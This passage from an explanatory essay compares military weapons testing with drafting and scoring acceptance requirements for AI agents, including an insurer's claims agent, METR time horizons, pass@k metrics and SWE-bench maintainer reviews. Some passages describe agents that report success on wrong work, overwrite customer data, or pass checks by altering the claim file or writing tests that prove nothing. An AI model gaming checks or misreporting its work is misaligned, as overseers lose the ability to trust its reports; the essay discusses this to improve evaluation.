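The disputes over the F-35 fighter and a new version of the DDG-51 destroyer were expensive exceptions, however, and resolving them involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs. For the destroyer, Gilmore wanted missiles fired at an unmanned, remotely controlled ship carrying the actual defensive equipment, because it is unsafe to fire them at a crewed ship from close range. Simulations had failed to reproduce the results of many such tests. A program manager who had budgeted only for what the requirements document specified would have had good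 reason to be upset.

A test limited to the requirement can miss serious weaknesses. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon was buying several models of heavily armored truck, known as MRAPs, to protect troops from roadside bombs. The program office planned to test them only against explosives of the size in the KPP threshold, which were smaller than bombs the enemy was already using. The test office insisted on larger ones, and according to DOT&E, the tests revealed serious vulnerabilities and stark differences in how well the models protected their crews. Tests at the threshold alone would not have shown those differences. The program developed changes for trucks already in the field, and the Army and Marine Corps considered the results when they chose which models to keep.

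Testers do not all agree with DOT&E. In *Flawed Application of DOE to OTE* (2013), a memo on statistical test design, DOT&E complained that most designs from the Navy's operational test force focused exclusively on verifying thresholds. A month later, that force rated the P-8A effective and suitable and recommended it for the fleet. The difference in approach may partly explain why the two offices interpreted the same test so differently.

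The test office has the better case on what testers should measure. By law, the Director must report whether a weapon is effective in combat, and compliance with a requirements document does not show that. But the officials are right that the contractor should not be penalized for failing at a task that nobody ordered. These positions are compatible if the report on the mission stays separate from the judgment on the contract. The best remedy for both sides is still to write the mission into the requirement at the start, when the sponsor can decide what it is worth and set aside money to test it.

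### The end of the joint requirements system

The Pentagon ordered the closure of its joint requirements system in August 2025 because it wanted to field weapons faster. In a version of the order dated November 7, it also said it wanted to involve industry earlier and link requirements more closely to budgets. It did not list badly chosen KPPs among its reasons.

Under the order, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council stops approving the services' requirements documents, as far as the law allows, and each service decides for itself what its weapons must do. The Council produces a yearly ranking of the military's most important operational problems. A new board, led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, picks problems from the top of that ranking and recommends funding from a dedicated reserve. A separate engineering group works with industry on possible solutions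 and tests them in experiments. The November version allowed 120 days to set up these bodies and rescind the old manuals, which put the changeover in early 2026.

The order does not mention KPPs, but it eliminates the manual that defined them. Programs with KPPs in their approved documents will probably keep them, and a service can still use the term for new ones. The Vice Chairman can still declare something a "joint performance requirement", but only in a signed memo that gives the legal basis. KPPs are therefore likely to continue more as a practice within the services than as a common rule.

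The change could ease the problem the P-8A exposed or make it worse. The services now have instructions to derive their priorities from statements of operational problems. A sponsor who starts with "we cannot find quiet submarines over a wide area" is less likely to end up with a list of altitudes and payloads. But the planned rule that the Council should check KPPs against the mission no longer has a place in the process, which leaves the service that wants the weapon to check its own requirements. That may be a smaller loss than it seems, since the Council had approved the requirements for both the P-8A and the E-2D.

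### Writing the requirement for an agent

The insurer has no joint council to consult and can put whatever it likes in the contract. Suppose its first draft reads:

> The agent will process at least 95% of claims of up to $5,000 without human help, in an average of under two minutes, and will be available 99.9% of the time.

An agent that refused every claim within seconds would meet the draft requirement. The draft has the same fault as the P-8A's requirements. It asks for speed, independence and availability, which are useful in an agent that settles claims correctly, but it never requires the agent to settle them correctly.

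The developer might offer to add accuracy figures for each step, such as reading the documents, checking the policy, looking for fraud, calculating the amount and sending the payment. That would repeat the fault in the VLA requirement. If each of the five steps is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, all five will be right in only about 90% of claims. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the insurer cannot rely on that calculation and has to follow whole claims to the end.

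The requirement would have the same fault as the Stryker's if its figures described only the model. The insurer will use the model with a document scanner, a connection to the payment system and clerks who take over difficult cases. A developer may reasonably refuse to be liable when the insurer's database goes down. But if the agent responds to an outage by paying the same claim twice, the customer's account is wrong whoever owns the database, and the requirement should count that claim as wrong. The scoring rules should specify which faults count and against whom.

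Because most claims are simple, the agent can have a high average score while getting many difficult claims wrong. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 claims are routine and 1,000 are difficult, and the agent gets 99% of the routine ones right but only 70% of the difficult ones. It scores 96.1% overall, but 300 of its 390 errors affect customers with difficult claims, who may have lost the most and be most likely to sue. A requirement with a separate minimum for difficult claims would expose this, as long as the insurer defines "difficult" before it sees the results.

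The counterpart to the brigade sensors would be a requirement that the agent attach a clear written reason to every claim it suspects of fraud. A language model can easily do this, but the reasons would do no good if they reached the investigators after the money had gone out, or if there were so many that the investigators stopped reading them. The insurer should measure fraudulent payments, since it wants to reduce them.

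A version written around the mission might look like this:

> The agent handles claims of up to $5,000 from first notice to payment or refusal, using the insurer's systems and working with its regular staff. At least 98% of claims must end within five working days with the correct payment or a justified refusal. The agent must reach 98% separately on routine claims, claims with missing or illegible documents, and claims that include forged evidence. It may pass up to 10% of claims to a clerk, and these are scored the same way.

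Without the limit on handovers, an agent could meet the standard by giving all the work to the clerks. The 98% is a placeholder, since a sensible figure depends on how well clerks do the job now and what errors cost. The insurer can keep its old figures for speed and availability as supporting requirements.

This version costs more to test. Someone has to work out the correct payment for each claim without relying on the agent, and each separate minimum needs enough claims of its own. Weapons sponsors have made the mistake of requiring mission results that nobody could afford to verify. In 2012, DOT&E warned that a KPP written as a probability in the Navy's draft requirements for a new ship radar would take hundreds of stand-in missiles to confirm. The Navy switched to measures such as time and range, which give more information per trial. The insurer can similarly record how many days each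 claim took and how many dollars the payment was off, as well as whether the claim passed.

Even a well-written requirement will leave things out. The insurer may realize halfway through testing that many of its customers write in Spanish, which the contract doesn't address. It should test the agent on Spanish claims and report those results separately from the contract score. If the agent does badly, the developer has not breached the contract, but the insurer has good reason to keep a clerk handling those claims.

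## How high to set the threshold

The insurer's contract requires 98% of claims to end correctly, but that figure was a placeholder. Weapons sponsors have based their thresholds on a model of how the weapon will work in service, on what they hope a new design can do, or on the performance of the system it replaces. Comparison with the old system has worked best, although it can mislead when the new system fails in different ways.

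### Working the number out from a model

The Army made 80% availability a key performance parameter (KPP) for the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, an armed drone it flies on reconnaissance and attack missions. It then used a model to calculate how long each part of the system would have to run between aborts (faults serious enough to end a mission) to achieve that availability. Those times became key system attributes, one tier below KPPs.

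In a 2010 user test, DOT&E measured 20 hours between aborts for the aircraft, instead of the required 100, and 20 hours for the ground station, instead of the required 300. But availability was 78%, only two percentage points below the requirement. If the model had been right, a system this unreliable would have been unavailable far more of the time.

The main operational test followed in the summer of 2012. DOT&E's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle* (2012) reports these times between aborts:

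| Part | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station | 150 hours | 44 hours |
| Aircraft | 100 hours | 55 hours |
| Camera and laser | 500 hours | 218 hours |
| Radar | 500 hours | 97 hours |

The drones were available 81% of the time, which met the KPP. According to DOT&E, the model was built on the assumption that most failures would end a mission, but in the test most did not. The program had expected trouble with both requirements and asked in July to postpone them until a later test. The day before the test ended, the Army agreed to postpone the reliability requirement. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council postponed the availability KPP in November, three months after the drones had met it.

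A much simpler model than the Army's shows how this can happen. If a drone runs for $M$ hours on average between failures that put it out of action, and stays out for $D$ hours each time, its availability is

$$A = \frac{M}{M + D}.$$

To reach 80%, $M$ has to be four times $D$. A drone that is out for 25 hours after each failure needs 100 hours between failures, but one that is back in five hours needs only 20. If the guess about how long the drone will be out is wrong, the reliability threshold will be wrong too.

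Later results support the decision to give the reliability figures little weight. In a follow-on test, DOT&E (2015) found 23 hours between aborts, short of the revised requirement of 42. Availability was still 87.4%, because repairs were quick and there was spare equipment. The Department of Defense (2019) reported 92% availability in service that year.

The 2012 pass was less convincing than it looks, however. The 2015 report gives availability in that test as 76%, apparently by a different measure, so the pass may have depended on how availability was defined. The unit also relied heavily on the contractor's maintenance experts, whom the Army expected to lose. And it completed only 223 of the 307 missions it attempted, so being available did not mean it could reliably complete missions.

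The Navy had a similar problem with the Virginia-class submarine's combat control system. The requirement for how accurately the crew had to estimate a target's position and course was based on a Navy study that linked this accuracy to the chance of a torpedo hit. In a 2011 test, many shots that failed the requirement hit anyway.

The insurer could make the same mistake by requiring 99.6% accuracy on each of five steps in order to get 98% of claims right. If its payment system rejects most misread policy numbers, the agent can misread more than 0.4% of policy numbers and still settle 98% of claims correctly. Accuracy on each step helps engineers find faults, but it is a poor reason to reject an agent that settles enough claims correctly. Both military models produced thresholds that were too strict. A model based on the wrong assumption that clerks would catch most errors would produce a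 threshold that was too low, and the insurer would learn of the problem through customer complaints.

### Writing down a hope

The Navy wanted its new Gerald R. Ford aircraft carriers to launch more flights than the Nimitz class they replace. The KPP was 160 flights a day in sustained operations and 270 in a surge. Nimitz carriers had demonstrated 120 and 240.

The new figures assumed 35 days of fair weather with unlimited visibility. They also assumed that aircraft emergencies, broken equipment, staff shortages and having to steer away from land would never disrupt flying. These things affect every carrier, and DOT&E predicted in 2014 that the Ford was unlikely to reach the threshold in combat. DOT&E planned to compare the ship's performance with both the KPP and the Nimitz record. Using both is sensible, because a Ford that managed 140 flights a day would miss its KPP but still beat the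 older ships by a sixth.

The approval process may have let such figures through too easily. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, retired Air Force colonel Mark Gunzinger describes a tacit bargain among the services' vice chiefs: "We'll support your requirements if you support our requirements."

An unrealistic threshold can do harm, even if it gives the contractor something to aim for. Officials who expect a system to miss its threshold get used to waiving thresholds, and they then have to decide which misses matter after seeing the results. DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper* says that this drone, too, lacked a realistic requirement for time between critical failures. When the MQ-9 missed four of 22 suitability measures, DOT&E dismissed three of the misses as not operationally significant and rated the drone suitable, even though its time between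 critical failures was well short of the requirement. That decision may have been right, but it would have been easier to trust if someone had said beforehand which measures were important enough to fail the program.

The Pentagon's distinction between threshold and objective would help if sponsors used it honestly. An insurer that would like 99.9% accuracy can make that the objective. The threshold should be the accuracy below which it would actually reject the agent.

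### Comparing with the system being replaced

The C-5M is an old Air Force cargo plane with new engines and other improvements meant to make it more reliable. Its KPP required it to be fit for missions 75% of the time. In a 30-day test that simulated wartime flying, three aircraft were fit 68% of the time, and 66% during the busiest six days. The old C-5 fleet was fit 56% of the time.

DOT&E then considered what the Air Force needed available aircraft for, which was moving cargo. It calculated that a fleet of C-5Ms with the demonstrated performance could carry enough to support the Pentagon's airlift plans and fly longer routes without stopping. It therefore did not consider the shortfall operationally significant.

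The comparison with the old fleet is persuasive but rough. Mechanics may give three test aircraft more attention than each aircraft in a whole fleet gets, while a surge works the aircraft harder than usual. Flying some of the old aircraft alongside them would have dealt with both problems.

DOT&E used the same reasoning when it passed the Virginia-class submarine despite the missed thresholds. The new boat was no worse than the Los Angeles class on any mission and was harder to detect, so a commander had no reason to prefer the older one.

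A baseline can also show that a threshold is too low. When the Navy modernized the Virginia's sonar, it set a reliability requirement below that of the existing sonar. The new sonar met that requirement but was still significantly less reliable than the old one.

Using the old system's performance as the threshold helps because people already know what that performance means in practice. People who have lived with a 56% cargo fleet know which deliveries arrive late. But the comparison has to cover everything the old system did, or it will miss a loss like the P-8A's inability to search a wide area for submarines. It is also little help in judging whether the old performance is still good enough. Surviving as well as the old aircraft may not be worth much if an enemy has better missiles than it did 20 years ago.

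For AI agents, the natural baseline is the person who does the work now. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organization, applied this baseline to its own work. All six models it tested, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, fell short of its standard for an employee.

The insurer may have no such standard, because few companies know how often their clerks are wrong. To find out, it would have to get experienced staff to settle a sample of past claims again without seeing the first answer. It would also have to choose which clerks to use as the standard. An average error rate of 1% might combine veterans at 0.5% with new hires at 3%, and the company already trusts the new hires with simple claims.

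### Accepting less, sooner

If the Air Force had held back the C-5M until it reached 75% availability, it would have lost 11 points of availability for each year it waited, because the old fleet was at 56% and the new aircraft at about 67%. Reaching 75% would have added another eight points. Engineers can keep improving an aircraft after it enters service, so waiting is worthwhile only if refusing the aircraft makes the improvement arrive sooner. On these figures, each year of delay would have to make it arrive more than 16 months sooner.

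That is the best argument for a lower threshold. The more common complaint, about bureaucracy, is weaker. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, and Dan Patt found that a requirement could spend more than 800 days in the joint approval process that the Pentagon has now abolished. Saving that time is worthwhile, but the Pentagon can approve a requirements document faster without lowering the threshold it sets.

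The argument against accepting less is that refusing sometimes gets the system fixed. The reconnaissance version of the Stryker vehicle failed its operational test because the whole system, including its sensors, was too unreliable. The Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the program to improve the vehicle before fielding it. The contractor's fixes made both the vehicle and its sensors significantly more reliable, and DOT&E found the vehicle suitable after another test. If the Army had accepted the vehicle as it was, the contractor would have had less reason to fix it quickly.

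The right threshold also depends heavily on whether the old system is still available. An insurer that starts an agent at a lower standard and keeps its clerks can quickly go back to them. If it has already dismissed the clerks, the comparison between them and the agent no longer justifies the lower standard, because the insurer can't choose the clerks instead.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

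The insurer also pays invoices from the shops that repair its customers' cars, a job for which the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk costs $10 an invoice and an agent costs $1. The clerk pays 1% of invoices wrongly, and a wrong payment by either one costs $400 on average to fix.

A clerk then costs the insurer $14 an invoice: $10 in wages and an average of $4 in errors. With an error rate of $e$, the agent costs $1 + 400e$ dollars. The two are equal when

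$$1 + 400e = 14, \qquad e = \frac{13}{400} = 3.25\%.$$

The agent can therefore make more than three times as many mistakes as the clerk before it costs the insurer more. At a 2% error rate, for example, the agent would cost $9 an invoice. On 10,000 invoices a month, the insurer would save $50,000 and make 100 extra mistakes.

Parity with the clerk would require 1%. The gap between the two standards depends on what a mistake costs compared with what the agent saves. If $c_h$ and $c_a$ are the costs per invoice of the human and the agent, $e_h$ is the human's error rate and $L$ is the cost of an error, the break-even rate is

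$$e^* = e_h + \frac{c_h - c_a}{L}.$$

| Cost of a wrong payment | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| $100 | 10% |
| $400 | 3.25% |
| $4,000 | 1.2% |

As mistakes become more expensive, the break-even error rate falls toward the clerk's error rate. It never falls below the clerk's rate as long as the agent is cheaper than the clerk and their mistakes cost the same.

The savings need as much scrutiny as the errors. If the supplier's engineers quietly kept fixing the agent during the trial, as the contractor's experts looked after the Gray Eagle, the insurer will have to pay for that work later. If the work cost an extra $4 an invoice, the break-even rate would fall to 2.25%.

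One practical argument for parity is that the insurer may not know $L$. If the true cost of a wrong payment is $800 instead of $400, the break-even rate is 2.1%. Setting the threshold at parity requires only the clerk's error rate, which the insurer can measure. A cautious insurer might start with parity in the first year and relax the threshold after seeing what the agent's mistakes cost. Whichever threshold it picks, the agent will have to do somewhat better in testing, because a limited number of trials leaves doubt about its true error rate.

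### When the agent's mistakes cost more

The calculation assumes that an agent's mistake costs the same as a clerk's. Often it won't.

**Correlated errors.** Clerks mostly make mistakes independently of one another. With 10,000 invoices a month and an error rate of 1%, the insurer would expect about 100 errors a month and rarely see more than 130. An agent could also average 1% by getting 0.5% wrong in a normal month and misreading a quarter of all invoices in one month out of 50, for example because a popular billing program has changed its layout. That month would bring about 2,500 wrong payments, costing $1 million at $400 each.

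If each error in a burst still costs $400, the average cost and the break-even rate stay the same. But the staff who correct errors could not handle 2,500 at once, and unpaid repair shops might stop taking the insurer's customers. If errors in a burst cost $1,000 each and make up half the total, the average error costs $700 and the break-even rate drops to 1.9%. Errors in a burst can also cost less than scattered ones, because one correction may reverse them all. At $100 each, they would raise the break-even rate to 5.2%. The insurer needs to find out which applies, but a one-month trial would probably contain no burst.

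Correlated errors also make double-checking less effective. If two agents each get 3% of invoices wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one invoice in 1,100. But if they use the same model and misread the same layout, the second agent will catch very few of the first one's errors.

**Irreversible errors.** The $400 average can include a few payments that the insurer never recovers. Suppose 95% of the clerk's mistakes cost $100 each to reverse, while the other 5% are payments to fraudsters that cost $6,100 each. The average is still $400. If 15% of the agent's mistakes are payments to fraudsters, because it is easier to fool with a forged invoice, its average mistake costs $1,000 and it breaks even at an error rate of 1.3%. If all its mistakes were payments to fraudsters, it would have to keep its error rate to 0.2%, a fifth of the clerk's.

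Reducing the cost of mistakes may be cheaper than demanding such a low error rate. The insurer could hold every payment to a new bank account for two days, or have a clerk approve it. Some losses, such as one that would bankrupt the company, are too large for an average to be any guide. Limiting what the agent can pay out protects against them better than any accuracy figure.

**Errors that others pay for.** Suppose the insurer bears only $100 of the $400, and the repair shop loses the other $300 in late payments and time on the phone. Counting only its own costs, the insurer would accept an error rate of up to 10%. At that rate, the shops' losses would rise from $3 to $30 an invoice, or from $30,000 to $300,000 a month.

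Even at 3.25%, where total costs are no higher than before, the shops would lose $9.75 an invoice while the insurer kept the savings. Unless the insurer compensates them, the shops are worse off if the agent errs more often than the clerk. This seems the strongest reason to require the agent to be at least as accurate as the clerk. It also suggests that an insurer that repays the shops in full can reasonably go back to 3.25%, since it bears the whole $400 itself.

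### What the success rate does to the size of the job

Raising the required success rate also shrinks the jobs an agent can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with what it calls a time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same for an 80% success rate. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

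$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Two published pairs of horizons show how much the level matters. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 and a half hours and just over one hour. The last column extends the curve through each pair to 99%, the standard needed to match the invoice clerk.

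| Model | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 9 seconds |

The last column is not believable, because it makes the newer model worse than the older one at 99%, although the newer model was much better at both measured levels. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. An organization that needs 99% reliability has to test for it on its own work.

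The measured figures are uncertain too. METR corrected its method in March 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a revised 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both models are now well behind the best, and METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are also getting harder to measure. The horizons also depend on estimates of how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that size, a rule that an agent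 needs an eight-hour horizon could really mean anything from three and a half hours to 18.

Figures from inside AI companies show the same trade-off on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to calculate that the agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes. Naam's figure for Google's agents is about nine minutes. Raising the required success rate from roughly half to 80% therefore makes the longest permitted task at least ten times shorter.

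Task length is still a crude basis for permissions. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models, so difficulty rises much less between three minutes and 30 than between 30 minutes and five hours. A manager who limited an agent to three-minute jobs might give up a lot of useful work for very little extra reliability.

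A 50% success rate would be useless for paying invoices, but it can save money on software jobs if an engineer checks the work. Suppose a job takes an engineer two hours, at $100 an hour. An agent's attempt costs $5, and the engineer needs 15 minutes to check it, for a total of $30. If the attempt fails, the engineer does the job as before. The company breaks even if the agent succeeds just 15% of the time, provided the engineer catches every failure. If the engineer misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $5,000, the break-even success rate rises to 75%.

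## What counts as a failure

The insurer wants 98% of claims to end correctly, but it has not said how to count a claim that the agent gets right on the second try, or one that an engineer has to fix. Choices like these can decide whether a system passes. When the Navy and the test office each scored the same test of an unmanned minehunting vehicle, the Navy's result was six times better.

### The Remote Minehunting System

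The Remote Minehunting System (RMS) was a 23-foot diesel vehicle that traveled partly submerged and towed a sonar. A Littoral Combat Ship, a type of small warship, would send it to look for mines while the ship stayed clear of them. The Navy began the program in 1993 and had spent nearly $700 million on it by 2015, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *One component of the LCS counter-mine package is in trouble* (2015).

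The Navy suspended the first operational test in June 2007. It canceled another, planned for September 2008, because the system was still too unreliable, according to DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)*. In 2010 the program went through the review that the law requires when a weapon's costs grow too much. The Pentagon let it continue but ordered a program to make the vehicle more reliable, with a target of at least 75 hours between operational mission failures.

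The Navy and DOT&E then estimated the vehicle's reliability very differently:

| Vehicle version | Navy (hours) | DOT&E (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, in 2010 | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| 4.2, tested in fall 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| 6.0, as of August 2015 | 39 | 25.0 |

The second row comes from a single set of tests. The vehicle reached two and a half times its target by the Navy's count, but less than half the target by DOT&E's.

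DOT&E objected to both the operating hours and the failure count behind the Navy's figure. The operating hours included time sailors spent studying sonar data after a mission, when the vehicle was out of the water and switched off. The failure count left out several failures that would have stopped a mission. DOT&E's count was still fairly lenient, because it included only failures that the ship's crew could not fully repair without outside help.

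The contractor's earlier tests had looked even better. The Department of Defense's *RMS December 2013 SAR* (2014) declared the reliability program a success after 855 hours of operation. The Navy's estimate then was 213.7 hours between failures, which matches four failures in 855 hours. But DOT&E put the contractor's testing in the water at 438 hours. If the 855 and 438 hours describe the same tests, as they seem to, four failures in 438 hours would give about 110 hours between failures, and two more failures would have put the vehicle below its target.

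There were probably more failures. DOT&E found that the contractor's rules excluded several critical failures and allowed extra maintenance if it took no more than two hours. The contractor also ran the vehicle from shore in calm conditions, so it avoided the stress of launch and recovery at sea. DOT&E thought the resulting figure was at least twice what it should have been.

The 75-hour target also excluded the sonar, much as the Stryker's requirement excluded its mission equipment. Both 2013 figures covered the vehicle alone, so the exclusion does not explain the gap between them. It mattered more in the next round. For fiscal year 2015, DOT&E's briefing on the value of operational testing gives 34.5 hours under the requirement's rules and 19.2 under operational ones. These figures closely match DOT&E's estimates from a fall 2014 test, which were 34.6 hours for the vehicle and at most 20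 for the whole system.

The Navy tried the system at sea from April to August 2015. In 265.7 hours of operation, it had 17 mission failures, or one every 15.6 hours. The crew launched vehicles 24 times and recovered them 18 times, and only 15 launches produced any of the expected mission data. Support boats had to tow a vehicle to port six times. With four vehicles available, the ship averaged five hours of minehunting a week. One vehicle seemed to be working at the end, but inspectors found that its sonar cable was dead.

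The Navy accepted that the vehicles broke down too often but maintained that the system could still do its job. DOT&E calculated that, at the pace of the test, searching the area planned for one ship would take all the vehicles the Navy meant to buy for 24 ships.

By then the Navy's own preliminary estimate was 39 hours (USNI News, *McCain, Reed Chide Navy Over Problems With LCS Mine Countermeasure Package*, 2015), lower than its estimate before the reliability program began. A letter from two senators prompted an independent review, and the Navy canceled the RMS in early 2016. According to DOT&E, the Navy concluded that measurements taken from shore had given it a false sense of the vehicle's maturity.

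Some of the rules had a sensible use. Leaving out sonar failures helps show whether the vehicle's builder has done its job, and a two-hour repair may be harmless if sailors can make it at sea. But the Navy used the resulting figures to argue that the vehicle was ready for production, and to support that argument it needed to know how often a ship's minehunting would stop.

### One set of results, three scores

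Suppose the insurer tests its agent on 1,000 claims, with these invented results:

| What happened | Claims |
|---|---|
| Correct at the first attempt, with no other effects | 900 |
| Correct after a tester saw a wrong answer and ran the claim again | 40 |
| Correct after the supplier's engineer restarted a stuck run | 25 |
| Correct, but the agent also overwrote another customer's bank details | 15 |
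| Wrong, although the agent reported success | 20 |

The supplier could count the first four rows and report 98%, exactly what the contract requires. The insurer could count only the first row and get 90%. A manager who relied on the agent's own reports would see 100%.

A retry is legitimate if it would also happen in service. An agent that notices its figures don't add up and recalculates before paying deserves full credit. The tester who reran 40 claims already knew the right answers, which nobody will know when real claims come in. Retrying a claim after the money has gone out may also just pay it twice.

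The engineer's 25 rescues resemble the tows to port. They should count as failures unless the supplier will provide the same engineer, just as quickly, after the sale. Handing a claim to a clerk is different because the clerks are part of the configuration and the contract limits how often the agent can use them.

Partial credit is useful to engineers but misleading when deciding whether to deploy an agent. An agent that gets four of five steps right and then pays the wrong person would score 80%. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a better way to score coding agents. Each software project's maintainers decide which faults would make them reject a change. Any such fault brings the score to zero, and only changes without one earn points for qualities such as readability. The insurer could likewise give credit for a clear letter only when the payment is right.

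Silent errors are worse than visible ones because nobody looks for them. The RMS had silent errors too, when three vehicles came back aboard without having collected any minehunting data. To find an agent's silent errors, testers have to check what it did instead of what it reported. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, does this by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. That would catch a wrong payment, and overwritten bank details if they were in the same database, but not an email to the wrong customer.

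An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work. If the insurer only checks that each payment matches the amount in the claim file, an agent could pass by changing the file. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes by coding agents that were supposed to make software faster. Of 28 accepted changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests did not show that the new code was faster.

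FrontierCode guards against this by running the agent's tests on the original faulty code, where they must fail. Its task writers also try to get deliberately bad solutions past their own grading. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Strict checks can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from real software projects may reject valid solutions because the tests were written to check one particular change. The insurer would make the same mistake if its answer key allowed only $1,240 for a dented door when a competent adjuster could justify anything from $1,200 to $1,300.

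### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers have two standard ways to score repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

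Pass@10 is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts at a task, and pass^10 is the chance that it succeeds all ten times. Testers average each measure over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task scores almost 100% on pass@10 and about 3% on pass^10. A supplier can therefore cite pass@10 to advertise the agent as nearly perfect, and a buyer can cite pass^10 to call it nearly useless.

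The average success rate is not enough to work out pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task. A second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, so it also averages 90%. Over eight attempts, the figures are

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^8) \approx 58\%.$$

To tell these agents apart, testers have to run each task several times. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of Yao and colleagues' test in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-run success rate to measure consistency separately. The first agent would get 0.48 and the second 0.65.

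Pass^8 measures the chance that an agent gets the same task right eight times in a row, averaged over tasks. The chance of getting eight different customers' claims right in a row, if they arrive at random, is 43% for both agents. The second agent's advantage is that its failures are concentrated in half the tasks. If the insurer can recognize those tasks in advance, it can give them to clerks and let the agent do the rest.

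Pass@k is a fair measure when someone can easily and reliably pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can ask for ten versions of a program and keep the one that works. Pass@k would be of little use to an insurer, which can't send ten payments and then choose the correct one.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

The best-known comparison of automated scoring with expert judgment is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. An AI model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. METR examined whether the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would agree with the test results.

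METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects, who reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the tasks. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also included 47 changes by human programmers, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell the reviewers who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR treated this as a measure of how much reviewers disagree and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in one project to 43 in another.

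Many of the changes were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which an organization might tolerate in software it plans to throw away. Others were rejected because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem at all. The choice of scorer also affects how large a job an agent seems able to do. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the automated tests and eight minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions.

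The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they got a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. But reviewers also ignored missing tests, which favored the models. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, found a starker difference on longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the changes that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use.

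All these models are now old, so the 24-point gap is a poor guide to current agents. FrontierCode, a test from Cognition, is a more recent attempt to measure the same thing. In June 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the test's 100 hardest tasks. A score on such deliberately difficult tasks doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed. Cognition has since moved on to version 2.0.

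A maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that the work is good either. *Merged, Not Measured* found that nine of 30 accepted changes meant to improve speed brought no significant gain or made things worse. Although a reviewer can judge whether code is readable by reading it, someone has to run it to find out whether it is faster. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 73.5% of the agents' attempts to tidy up code, and that many accepted changes introduced new quality problems.

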